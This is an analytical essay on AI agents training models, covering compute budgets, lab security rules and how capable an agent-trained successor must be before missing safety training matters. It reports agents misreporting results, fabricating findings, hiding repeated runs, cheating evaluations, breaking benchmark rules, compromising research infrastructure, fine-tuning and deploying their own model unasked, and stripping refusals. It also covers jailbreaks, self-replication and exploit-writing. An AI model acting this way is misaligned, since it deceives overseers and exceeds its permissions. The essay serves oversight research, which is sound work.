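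Two differences could explain why Mirendil's agents wrote an entire training system despite the weakness in inference code. OpenAI's figure describes attempts at individual tasks, whereas Mirendil's describes the code left at the end of a successful project, during which its researcher could send agents back to try again as often as the budget allowed. Mirendil's task was also pretraining, which does not depend on fast inference the way reinforcement learning does.

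Agents still need human help with longer tasks. Among the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a human four to eight hours, over half involved at least one intervention. Other tasks failed, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of this length without help. By November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen. A project like Mirendil's consists of hundreds of such tasks, so at these success rates it would soon stall without someone to correct the agents, although one person could probably correct many of them.

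OpenAI's staff have run more experiments as agents have given them more help. In August, the number of experiments per person running them was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its supply of chips also grew a great deal over this period. Agents make experiments easier to launch, but the additional chips would have raised the number even without them.

### Anthropic and Google

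According to 字母榜, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. That figure doesn't directly measure the role of agents in training runs, because the codebase includes much besides training programs. The closest published case of agents launching training on one of Anthropic's own frontier models is still Claude Sonnet 5's tiny post-training job on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8.

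Google uses an agent called AlphaEvolve to improve its AI training, its chip designs and the scheduling of work in its data centres, as 字母榜 also notes. An agent can therefore contribute to a large run without launching it. For example, if an agent speeds up a kernel that engineers then use to train a frontier model, its work affects the whole run. Counting only the jobs that agents start would miss this contribution, but nearly all runs would soon qualify if we counted every one that includes agents' code.

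### From an experiment to a large run

Agents can often run small experiments with no approval beyond the original budget, as in PostTrainBench, or with only a person's agreement to the estimated cost, as with Hugging Face's training tool. In a frontier laboratory, an idea must pass more steps before it reaches the most expensive run.

According to OpenAI, researchers usually design an improvement, write evaluations to measure its effect, and build the infrastructure to test it at larger scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, then add the ideas that worked to a core training run. Agents now help with all these steps, but people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

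The data on agents' activity is consistent with this, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that agents produce at OpenAI. But the share of text is a poor measure of influence, because an agent might write thousands of lines of code for an experiment and a single sentence recommending a much larger run.

People also depend on agents for the evidence behind their decisions. If an agent ran the small experiments, chose which ones to repeat and wrote the summary, the person who approves the large run is relying on the agent's honesty and care. An approval is worth less if nobody checks the results independently. At Mirendil, the same researcher directed the experiments, judged their results and could stop the work, which left much of the checking to one person.

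Security rules also impose limits. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran code during training. It brought the service back with much stricter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. From August, researchers could run a model called Astra only in higher-security environments, because early evidence indicated that it might have critical hacking abilities.

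These restrictions changed which models OpenAI trained more than how much it trained. In the week after the August rules took effect, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. For both percentages to hold, the other models must have had nearly three times as much compute to begin with:

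0.85 × 59.2% ÷ 17.2% ≈ 2.9

Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of this compute, and the total fell by only about 2%. That share may not be typical, because most Astra-class work between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safety and security measures. OpenAI concludes that researchers will find other uses for chips when a rule prevents the original one. So a rule that stops agents from training one model can leave them more compute for others, unless it also covers those models or limits total compute.

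OpenAI set out broader rules in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarizes the approach as alignment, isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, from training to deployment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the isolation holds. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

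The November rules also require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. OpenAI supports these decisions with safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Because of these reviews, if an agent trained a model without safety training, the developer would have to justify using that model as an agent inside the company.

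However, a review at that point comes after the compute has been used and the model exists. Limiting what an agent may launch is a separate safeguard. A laboratory could have strict rules for using new models while letting agents train them freely, or the other way round.

### What the companies have not published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much compute agent-launched jobs use inside the company. OpenAI's September figures cover the agents' running time, token costs, kinds of work and the number of experiments. OpenAI's one detailed account of training compute divides the chips by model, not by whether a person or an agent started the job. The headings of its November follow-up include agent use, labor costs, researchers' time, lines of code and experiments, but not compute by who launched the job.

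These measures can't replace the missing one. Suppose agents launch 10,000 small experiments that take two GPU-hours each, for a total of 20,000 GPU-hours. If another agent restarts a stalled run on 100,000 chips, that run uses the same amount in 12 minutes. The small experiments would dominate a count of experiments, while the restarted run would dominate a count of compute. Whether the second agent had "launched" anything would depend on whether people had authorized restarts in advance.

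Outsiders have learned little more about Anthropic. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's proposal for measuring AI development includes how a company allocates its compute, so it evidently finds such figures useful. The most informative figures for this question would be the share of training compute used by jobs that agents launched and the size of the largest job an agent could start without asking anyone.

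## What keeps the jobs that agents run alone small?

Agents that fine-tune models on their own run small jobs mainly because they lack the skill to use more compute well. In pretraining, what limits them depends on the model's size. With a few thousand dollars, an agent could train a model of several billion parameters, far larger than any that an agent has clearly pretrained on its own. Much larger models would need hundreds of chips at once, and the chips' owners have good reasons to keep a person in charge.

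### Money

An agent's work costs money for the tokens it reads and writes, and for the chips it trains on. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, one A100 for up to 12 hours to work on research problems. The average run read 14.7 million tokens and wrote 0.18 million, which cost $4.31. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, the full 12 hours would cost $18, about four times as much as the tokens.

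When jobs are this small, a stronger agent can cost as much as the chip. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, so the same tokens would cost up to $79. The real bill would be lower, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and providers usually discount repeated text. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) used the cheap GPT-5-mini for more than a thousand two-hour runs on ordinary processors, because a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

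Larger jobs reverse this. If the agent trained a model ten times larger on ten times as much data, the chip bill would rise from $18 to $1,800. The token bill would hardly change, because the agent would not have to make more decisions than before. The price of tokens is therefore not a reason to keep jobs small.

The chips for one larger job are also affordable. At $2.50 an hour, the 3,000 GPU-hours that each agent had in InnovationEval cost $7,500. A common rule of thumb is to pretrain on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the whole budget would pay for one model of 6 billion parameters:

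6 × 6 billion × 120 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 20 times the size of the largest model an agent has clearly pretrained alone. But money limits how many large jobs an agent can run much more than it limits the size of one, and agents make progress by trying many things and discarding most of them. Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes out of 700, and 700 jobs at $7,500 each would cost more than $5 million.

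### Access to chips

Published tests are small partly because their designers want others to be able to repeat them. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose problems that fit on a single GPU and take no more than a day, so that a laboratory without a cluster could use their benchmark.

Even researchers with many chips tend to divide them among separate runs. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used 200 H200s for 24 hours to evaluate one agent. The agent attempted 20 tasks ten times each, with one chip per attempt. The same 4,800 GPU-hours could have gone into one large training job, but a single result would not have shown whether the agent was good or lucky.

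A planned benchmark would allow much larger jobs. OpenRSI, a research project co-led by groups at MIT-IBM and Amazon, has described a pretraining task in which an agent designs an optimizer and tests it on six models. The smallest has 550 million parameters and trains on 8 GPUs, and the largest has 2.5 billion and trains on 128. The agent would have 18,432 H100-hours per run, which is six times the InnovationEval budget and would cost about $46,000 at $2.50 an hour. Training all six models once takes about 3,600 H100-hours, so the agent could train the full set about five times. The project has published only a preview and is asking sponsors for compute, which is fairly direct evidence that access to compute is a limit at this scale.

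An agent with a Tinker account and a few hundred dollars has all the access it needs for a modest fine-tuning job.

### InnovationEval

InnovationEval shows how well agents use compute when they have plenty of it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to think of post-training methods, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Owen and Bye compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either agent to have seen it in training.

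On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But the method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical jobs until one scored well. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that the task didn't allow, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's method gave no improvement over the baseline.

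Both agents wrote reports that implied success. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated jobs only in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out. The transcripts show that both agents had recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Both agents also described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate.

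Newer models released before Owen and Bye finished had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its report, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, and the change it presented as its main idea contributed little to its score. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the published result, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, and the agents also had trouble making a good idea work.

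SDPO was a demanding standard because it is a success that its inventors chose to publish. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions would also have found nothing as good. The test also covered only one problem. But the agents that already knew the answer had a much easier task than a human inventor, so their failure is harder to excuse.

### When more compute doesn't help

ResearchGym examined the same question using five problems from award-winning or highlighted 2025 papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues left the data, the scoring code and the older methods in place but removed each paper's new method. GPT-5 beat the best older method in one of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the subtasks. In the successful run, it also beat the paper's own method.

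The agent's scores stopped improving after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and another $10 for tokens, the agent spent them mostly on retries. They also told the agent the main idea of the missing method. On a problem about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, it implemented the idea faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the older method it was supposed to beat.

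*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faster chips improve agents' papers. Its system, ResearchArena, had three agents run experiments and write 117 computer-science papers. One of the agents, Codex, then repeated the topics that need GPUs, using H100s instead of slower A6000s. Its average score from AI reviewers, who could inspect the code and logs, fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experiment design, not compute, is the bottleneck. That is probably right for Codex, but Codex planned the fewest experiments of the three agents, about six per paper, so it had the least use for a faster chip.

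These agents are older than the best ones of late 2026, and the tests with GPT-5 are especially dated. Owen and Bye say *InnovationEval*'s newer models did better than older ones would have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a more recent test, in which agents were given the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents' poor awareness of their resources was one of five recurring problems.

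Agents use long budgets much better when a program can score every attempt. In Prime Intellect's follow-up, Fable 5 was still improving its training recipe after more than a week. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two unpublished papers, also distinguishes research that is easy to check from research that isn't. So an agent can probably use a much larger budget to tune a known recipe, but not to decide what is worth training.

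### How agents waste compute

Many agents, like Shanghai AI Laboratory's, organize their experiments as a tree. Au and colleagues found that these agents did not carry what they learned about errors from one branch to another. In one such system, 46% of the bugs the agent encountered had already come up elsewhere in the tree. With the same language model, adding a shared list of known errors and fixes cut this to 7.8% and raised the share of programs that ran without an error from 55% to 79%.

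Agents also stopped with plenty of budget left, often before tuning settings such as the learning rate, and explicit instructions to tune them improved results on seven of nine tasks. Other agents kept working on a branch that had failed repeatedly. To get them out, Au and colleagues gave each branch a probability distribution, Beta(α, β), that describes how good it is likely to be. After an experiment with score *r*, between 0 and 1, the program updates it:

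α → α + r

β → β + (1 − r)

When the agent gets stuck, the program draws a random number from each branch's distribution and continues with the branch that has the highest number. This usually selects a good branch, but one with few experiments still has a chance. All these tests used small tables of data on ordinary processors, where mistakes waste little computation, so the savings may be different for language models.

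Stopping weak jobs early saves more. Suppose an agent has 16 recipes and a full job takes 16 hours. Finishing all of them takes 256 hours. If the agent instead runs each for one hour, continues only the better half, and halves the number again at two, four and eight hours, the total is 48 hours. But a recipe that leads early may fall behind later, as happened when Chen and colleagues ran agents' ten-minute programs for an hour.

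Agents also have trouble telling a failed job from a slow one. In one ResearchGym run, the agent launched three jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In another, it checked a stalled job more than 55 times without noticing that the log had stopped changing. Tools for running jobs in parallel made the agent's results worse.

The most promising way to save compute is to predict which experiments are worth running. Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step. A language model then compared the programs in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The researchers used pairs because language models were unreliable at predicting exact scores. In a second version, another agent could run small pilot experiments before the comparison.

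On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score after 24 hours rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with comparisons alone and to 0.729 with pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have reached 0.748, so the pilots achieved most of the possible gain. Both versions took about 15 hours to reach the score that the original agent reached in 24.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to training research agents by reinforcement learning. One set of chips can generate text for many attempts at once, but each experiment needs its own machine, so the experiments become the main cost. They had a language model predict the results of most experiments and actually ran the experiments for only about 10% of the groups of attempts. They used the real results to correct bias in the predictions and to decide how much weight to give the predictions. Training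 became three to four times faster, and the agents did at least as well.

People can also reduce the compute each job needs by improving the training code, and newer models help with that. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 sped up a fine-tuning script as much in about 4.4 hours as people working with Opus 4.6 did in eight. An agent could use the savings from any of these methods to run larger jobs or more small ones.

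### What gets harder as a job grows

Agents had trouble with GPU work even on one chip. Reviewers in ResearchArena judged the experiments too limited in 56% of the papers that needed a GPU and 40% of the others. Zhang and colleagues blame software problems, memory limits and unstable training. Larger jobs add difficulties that don't arise on a single chip.

**Splitting the model.** The simplest way to use several chips is to give each one a complete copy of the model and different text, then average the gradients after every step. At 16 bytes per parameter, this stops working on H100s at about 5 billion parameters, because the copy no longer fits. The program then has to divide the model, for example by putting different layers on different chips. Each batch moves through them like a product on an assembly line, and chips wait while the line fills and empties. With *p* groups of layers and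 a batch cut into *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight groups and eight pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, the idle time falls to 10%, but very small pieces use each chip less efficiently. Another method splits every matrix across several chips, which must then exchange results within each layer over very fast connections. Large runs combine these methods, and a bad combination can waste most of the budget.

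By the usual formula, training OpenRSI's largest planned model takes about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as training its next largest. The project budgets ten times as many GPU-hours for the larger model and plans to train it on 128 chips instead of 32. Communication between chips could explain some of the difference, though the project may simply have budgeted more GPU-hours than it needs.

**Hardware failures.** When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, each chip interrupted the job about once every 50,000 hours on average. At that rate, a job on eight chips would run for about 260 days between failures, and an agent could ignore the problem, but a job on 1,600 chips would fail every 31 hours. If the program saves its progress every hour, each failure would lose half an hour of work on average, which is 800 GPU-hours, or $2,000. Every ten minutes that the agent leaves the failed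 job stopped would cost another $670.

**Late instabilities.** Training can go well for days before the prediction error suddenly jumps. Sometimes this happens because numbers inside the network have slowly grown too large for the chip's number format. Moonshot saw this growth with the Muon optimizer in a trial before Kimi K2, and added a step to limit it. A five-minute job ends before such problems appear, so an agent that has tuned a recipe on thousands of short jobs may have no evidence about them. After a jump, someone has to decide whether to wait, skip some data or return to an earlier checkpoint.

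**One attempt.** An agent that succeeds once in 15 tries, as GPT-5 did in ResearchGym, has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 15 tries:

1 − (14/15)¹⁵ ≈ 0.64

This assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which wasn't true across five different problems, but it shows how much agents benefit from repetition. If the same budget pays for only one job, the chance of success is 7%. Human teams reduce the risk of a large run by first testing the recipe at several smaller sizes. An agent could do the same, but it would have to report those tests accurately.

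### Trust

An owner who lets an agent use a large cluster has to trust what the agent reports. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues checked every paper against the files the agent had produced.

| Agent | Results or methods that don't match the files | False references | Experiments too limited | Average hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 13.0 |
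| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 4.1 |

Kimi Code invented results and reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code did the most thorough experiments but sometimes made up results when an experiment failed. Codex was the most honest, partly because it often described its work as a small pilot study and claimed little.

Better models have not removed the problem. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its own documentation for GPT-5.6. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. R&D World reports that the time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and that METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated.

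Misleading reports are a smaller problem when jobs are small, because a person who suspects a report can rerun the job for a few dollars. Rerunning a $1 million job costs another $1 million. Owen and Bye point out that having to check every result makes agents less valuable. An owner therefore has good reason to want more evidence of an agent's honesty before a large job than before a small one, even if the agent is equally skilled at both.

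There is little direct evidence that owners withhold chips because they distrust agents. Epoch AI didn't approve individual jobs in InnovationEval, so distrust doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle at $7,500. In the larger projects that companies have described, people still decided whether to scale up, but the companies may also have been worried about security or simply wanted to control spending.

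### Which limit binds now

Fine-tuning jobs stay small because agents lack skill. An agent can rent what it needs to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model for a few hundred dollars, but in PostTrainBench many agents stopped before their ten hours ran out, and in InnovationEval they spent part of a much larger budget on pointless repeats. Money becomes the limit only when an agent wants to do reinforcement learning at the scale developers do. If post-training Inkling took 10²³ FLOP, which is a guess, it would need about 70,000 H100-hours and cost around $180,000.

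For pretraining up to a few billion parameters, the main limit is the preference for running many small experiments over training one larger model. If an agent's only goal were to produce the largest possible model, it could go well beyond 286 million parameters with the budgets agents already get.

At tens of billions of parameters and above, access and trust are the main limits. The agent needs a large block of chips, and somebody has to approve a job that may cost millions and is too expensive to repeat. Agents wrote nearly all the code for Mirendil-Base, so the harder part is probably deciding which results to believe. If agents had better judgment and reported their results more honestly, there would be less reason to keep a person in charge, although a company might still insist on one for security.

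## How capable must a successor be before missing safety training matters?

Missing safety training starts to matter when a successor (a model that an agent has trained and that could later act as an agent itself) can do serious damage with little human help. Agents usually train models with a few billion parameters, which are far below that point. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are near it, and past it on some hacking tests. An agent can fine-tune a trillion-parameter model for a few hundred dollars, so a successor's abilities depend mostly on which checkpoint the agent started from.

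### Inherited and trained capability

A successor can learn an ability during the agent's own training job or inherit it from the checkpoint. If the agent starts from random weights, the successor inherits nothing. A model of 286 million parameters trained this way can do little harm, however good the recipe, because all its abilities must come from the agent's small training job.

A fine-tuned model inherits almost all of its abilities from the checkpoint it starts from. A modest LoRA job on Kimi K2 adds less than 0.001% to the compute of its pretraining, and the result can still do most of what Kimi K2 could. Claude Sonnet 5's winning job on the early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 was probably small enough for one H100 to do the arithmetic in about an hour, yet it produced a model close to the frontier. The compute used for fine-tuning is therefore a very poor measure of how dangerous the resulting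 model is. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities, and an agent that checks only one benchmark may not notice, so the checkpoint's test results give only a rough estimate of the successor's abilities.

### What a base model still lacks

A checkpoint that never had safety training is usually a base model, which needs a lot more training to become a capable agent that can follow instructions, use tools and work on a task for hours.

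In PostTrainBench (Rank et al.), a few worked examples in the prompt closed about a quarter of the gap between the base models and their makers' post-trained versions. They closed half of it in graduate science, a third in programming, an eighth in competition mathematics and almost none in function calling. Much of the knowledge is already in the base model, but the skill of operating software, which every agent needs, comes almost entirely from post-training. Agents are good at teaching that skill, and the best now get these models to 94% on the function-calling test in ten hours. But the test requires only one correct command at a time, which is much easier than a day of unsupervised work.

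More post-training also adds a great deal to a model that has already had some. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared with 44 for K3. The difference in hacking is much bigger. On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), K3 solved 33% of the tasks and a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

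The objection is therefore correct about base models. An agent that downloads a strong base model and works alone would develop only part of the model's potential capability, because it has neither the compute nor the skill for post-training on Moonshot's scale.

An agent can also start from a finished model and inherit its post-training. That model will have had some safety training, so safety training would be missing only if the agent's own training later wore it away. This seems easy to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training.

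Existing models' safety training often does little to prevent their use for hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied after being asked again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but government testers similarly found that the safeguards of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 allowed exploit development. A successor that doesn't refuse is therefore not much more available to hackers than the models it came from.

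The difference could be larger outside hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 does block some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models do. Safety training is also meant to make a model accept human oversight, which these hacking tests don't measure. Missing refusals can matter even in a fairly weak model, because a person with bad intentions can make up for its weakness with patience and skill. When nobody intends harm, a failure to accept oversight matters only if the model is capable enough to cause trouble by itself.

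### How far behind open-weight models are

If a successor is about as capable as the checkpoint it starts from, a successor built now could be about as capable as the best open-weight models. Those models trail the best public closed models by three to ten months, depending on the measure.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on another index from Artificial Analysis and finds when a public closed model first matched it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Barry describes Epoch AI's separate index for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,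 separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | general capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
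| Barry | hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, just behind the two leaders.

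The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can't train towards questions they have never seen. By that measure, K3.1 Pro may be more than 93 days behind. It is less clear that open-weight models are weaker at hacking than at other things. Epoch AI's two indexes suggest they are, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was released in June. The model was similar to a closed model from December in general ability and to one from February in hacking.

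All these comparisons use publicly released closed models. Laboratories may have had equally strong models months before releasing them, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

### Completing long tasks unaided

There is no accepted test for "capable enough", but four abilities would be reasonable signs, and outsiders can observe all of them. The most general is finishing a long task without help, because a successor that gets stuck every half hour needs a person nearby.

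A model's time horizon is the length of tasks that it completes only half the time. In Mozilla's fit, closed models have time horizons 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models at any given date. The fit gives Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours, so the best open-weight model of that month would have had one of about seven hours. With a lag of 4.4 months, open-weight models would have reached 12 hours around the end of June.

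K3.1 Pro is stronger than the models of June. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, though Maier points out that Moonshot chose the conditions of its comparisons. Moonshot also describes a long project in which K3.1 Pro built a walking simulation of the human body, found and corrected 36 errors in the anatomical model, and got the figure to walk for 11.2 seconds. This is an anecdote, but a successor would need to do this kind of work.

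PostTrainBench tests its small models on short questions. Even after professional post-training, these models fail more than a quarter of the time at writing single Python functions, so they can't complete long projects. Somewhat larger models do better. For example, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned works through ten-hour post-training sessions with respectable results.

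### Breaking into networks

AISI's main test for this is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. In a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

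A one-in-ten success rate can still be useful in a program that anyone can run again. A GLM-5.2 attempt costs about $46, so ten attempts cost about $460, and with a 10% chance each time there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. However, the defenders of a real network may notice the failed attempts. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way in. K3's result therefore shows that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, also found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, though K3 solved nothing in the hardest set.

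Newer models have gone further in writing exploits. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in 41 tasks built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Then GLM-5.3 came out in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested it on security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

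Moonshot removed security-related data from the later stages of K3.1 Pro's pretraining and from its reinforcement learning before releasing the weights. This lowered the exploit score from 90.5% to 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still solves four in five tasks within three attempts. The test is easier than it sounds. The model gets the source code and a hint, and K3 solved a third of these tasks but none of the Chrome ones. An agent might recover some of the lost ability by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security data. No published test has measured how much training that would take.

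These results don't directly show how models would perform against a network with active defenders. I would not infer much safety from that, because models have quickly gone from completing the early steps of the undefended version to finishing it.

### Staying online without an owner

A successor that could keep itself running on rented machines would be hard to switch off. AISI's 2025 benchmark RepliBench splits this ability into getting machines and money, copying the model's weights, and keeping the copy running. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could rent cloud servers and copy poorly protected weights, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Today's best open-weight models are much more capable, so those results are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

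A successor based on an open-weight model is easier to copy because most of its weights are already on the internet. If the agent used LoRA, only the adapter needs to be copied. For Kimi K2, an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model would take about 20 GB.

Paying for the hardware is harder. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 1.4 TB, which requires a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips. If each chip costs $5 an hour, which is a guess, the server costs about $29,000 a month. The successor would have to earn the money, steal it or break into someone else's server, and the owner of such an expensive machine would probably notice that it was in use. A 4-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop, but it isn't nearly skilled enough to keep itself running there.

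The intermediate cases are harder to judge. At four bits per weight, the fine-tuned Qwen3.6 takes up 17.5 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, hardware costs only delay this ability by some months.

### Training a further model

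Open-weight models have improved quickly as trainers. In the March results of PostTrainBench, the agent running Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 7.2%, slightly below the untrained base models, and the best open-weight agent, GLM-5, reached 13.9%. Kimi K3 now scores 32.0%, almost level with Opus 4.8, and the fine-tuned Qwen3.6 scores just under 30%.

All of these agents were training models weaker than themselves. A chain of successors keeps its abilities only if each model trains one at least as strong as itself, and a model can do that with little compute by fine-tuning a copy of itself. Inkling has done this once, when instructed to, for a novelty task.

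### Which checkpoints agents choose

In most experiments, people choose the checkpoint, so there is little evidence about which ones agents prefer. Dan Austin's agent could choose between two model sizes and learned to pick the larger one 95% of the time. PostTrainBench required every agent to start from a base model, but a few broke the rules and submitted a finished chat model. Both cases suggest that agents take the strongest weights available, as one would expect when only the score counts.

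Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that trained a model without being asked to. The agent had to fix an application that was giving users wrong answers. The application was meant to translate plain requests into an invented query language, and it got every test question wrong. It ran on the same open-weight model as the agent. The agent concluded that the model was at fault, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, so that future copies of the agent would run on it too.

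Irregular's set-up made this fairly likely. The agent had the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the result, and the model could not have known the language because Irregular had invented it. Agents proposed fine-tuning less often when there was an obvious fix in the application itself, and even capable agents did not always complete the update. But in this case the agent started from the checkpoint it was already running on, which may become the usual choice in companies that host one model for everything.

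Irregular also showed that this kind of self-modification can remove a refusal the model had learned, so starting from a finished model gives only partial protection.

I know of no published count of how often agents add safety data without being asked. Rank and colleagues print a shortened record of Opus 4.5's programming session with Gemma 3. In it, the agent wrote a filter with more than 70 patterns to keep test questions out of the training data, as the rules required. No step in the record concerns harmful requests, which the rules didn't mention and the score didn't measure. One shortened record is weak evidence, but the agent's choices in it match its incentives.

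### Running, tools and supervision

A capable successor with no safety training does nothing until a person or program runs it. It then needs tools, such as a command line, passwords or a network connection, since a model that can only write text needs a person to act on what it writes. Even with tools, it can do harm only if nobody is watching closely enough to stop it.

In Irregular's experiment, the agent's update would have met all these conditions. The new model went into service straight after training, without separate approval, and it powered a coding agent with access to a company's software. Each of these steps can be ordinary engineering. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change the model at all, and who tests and approves the result.

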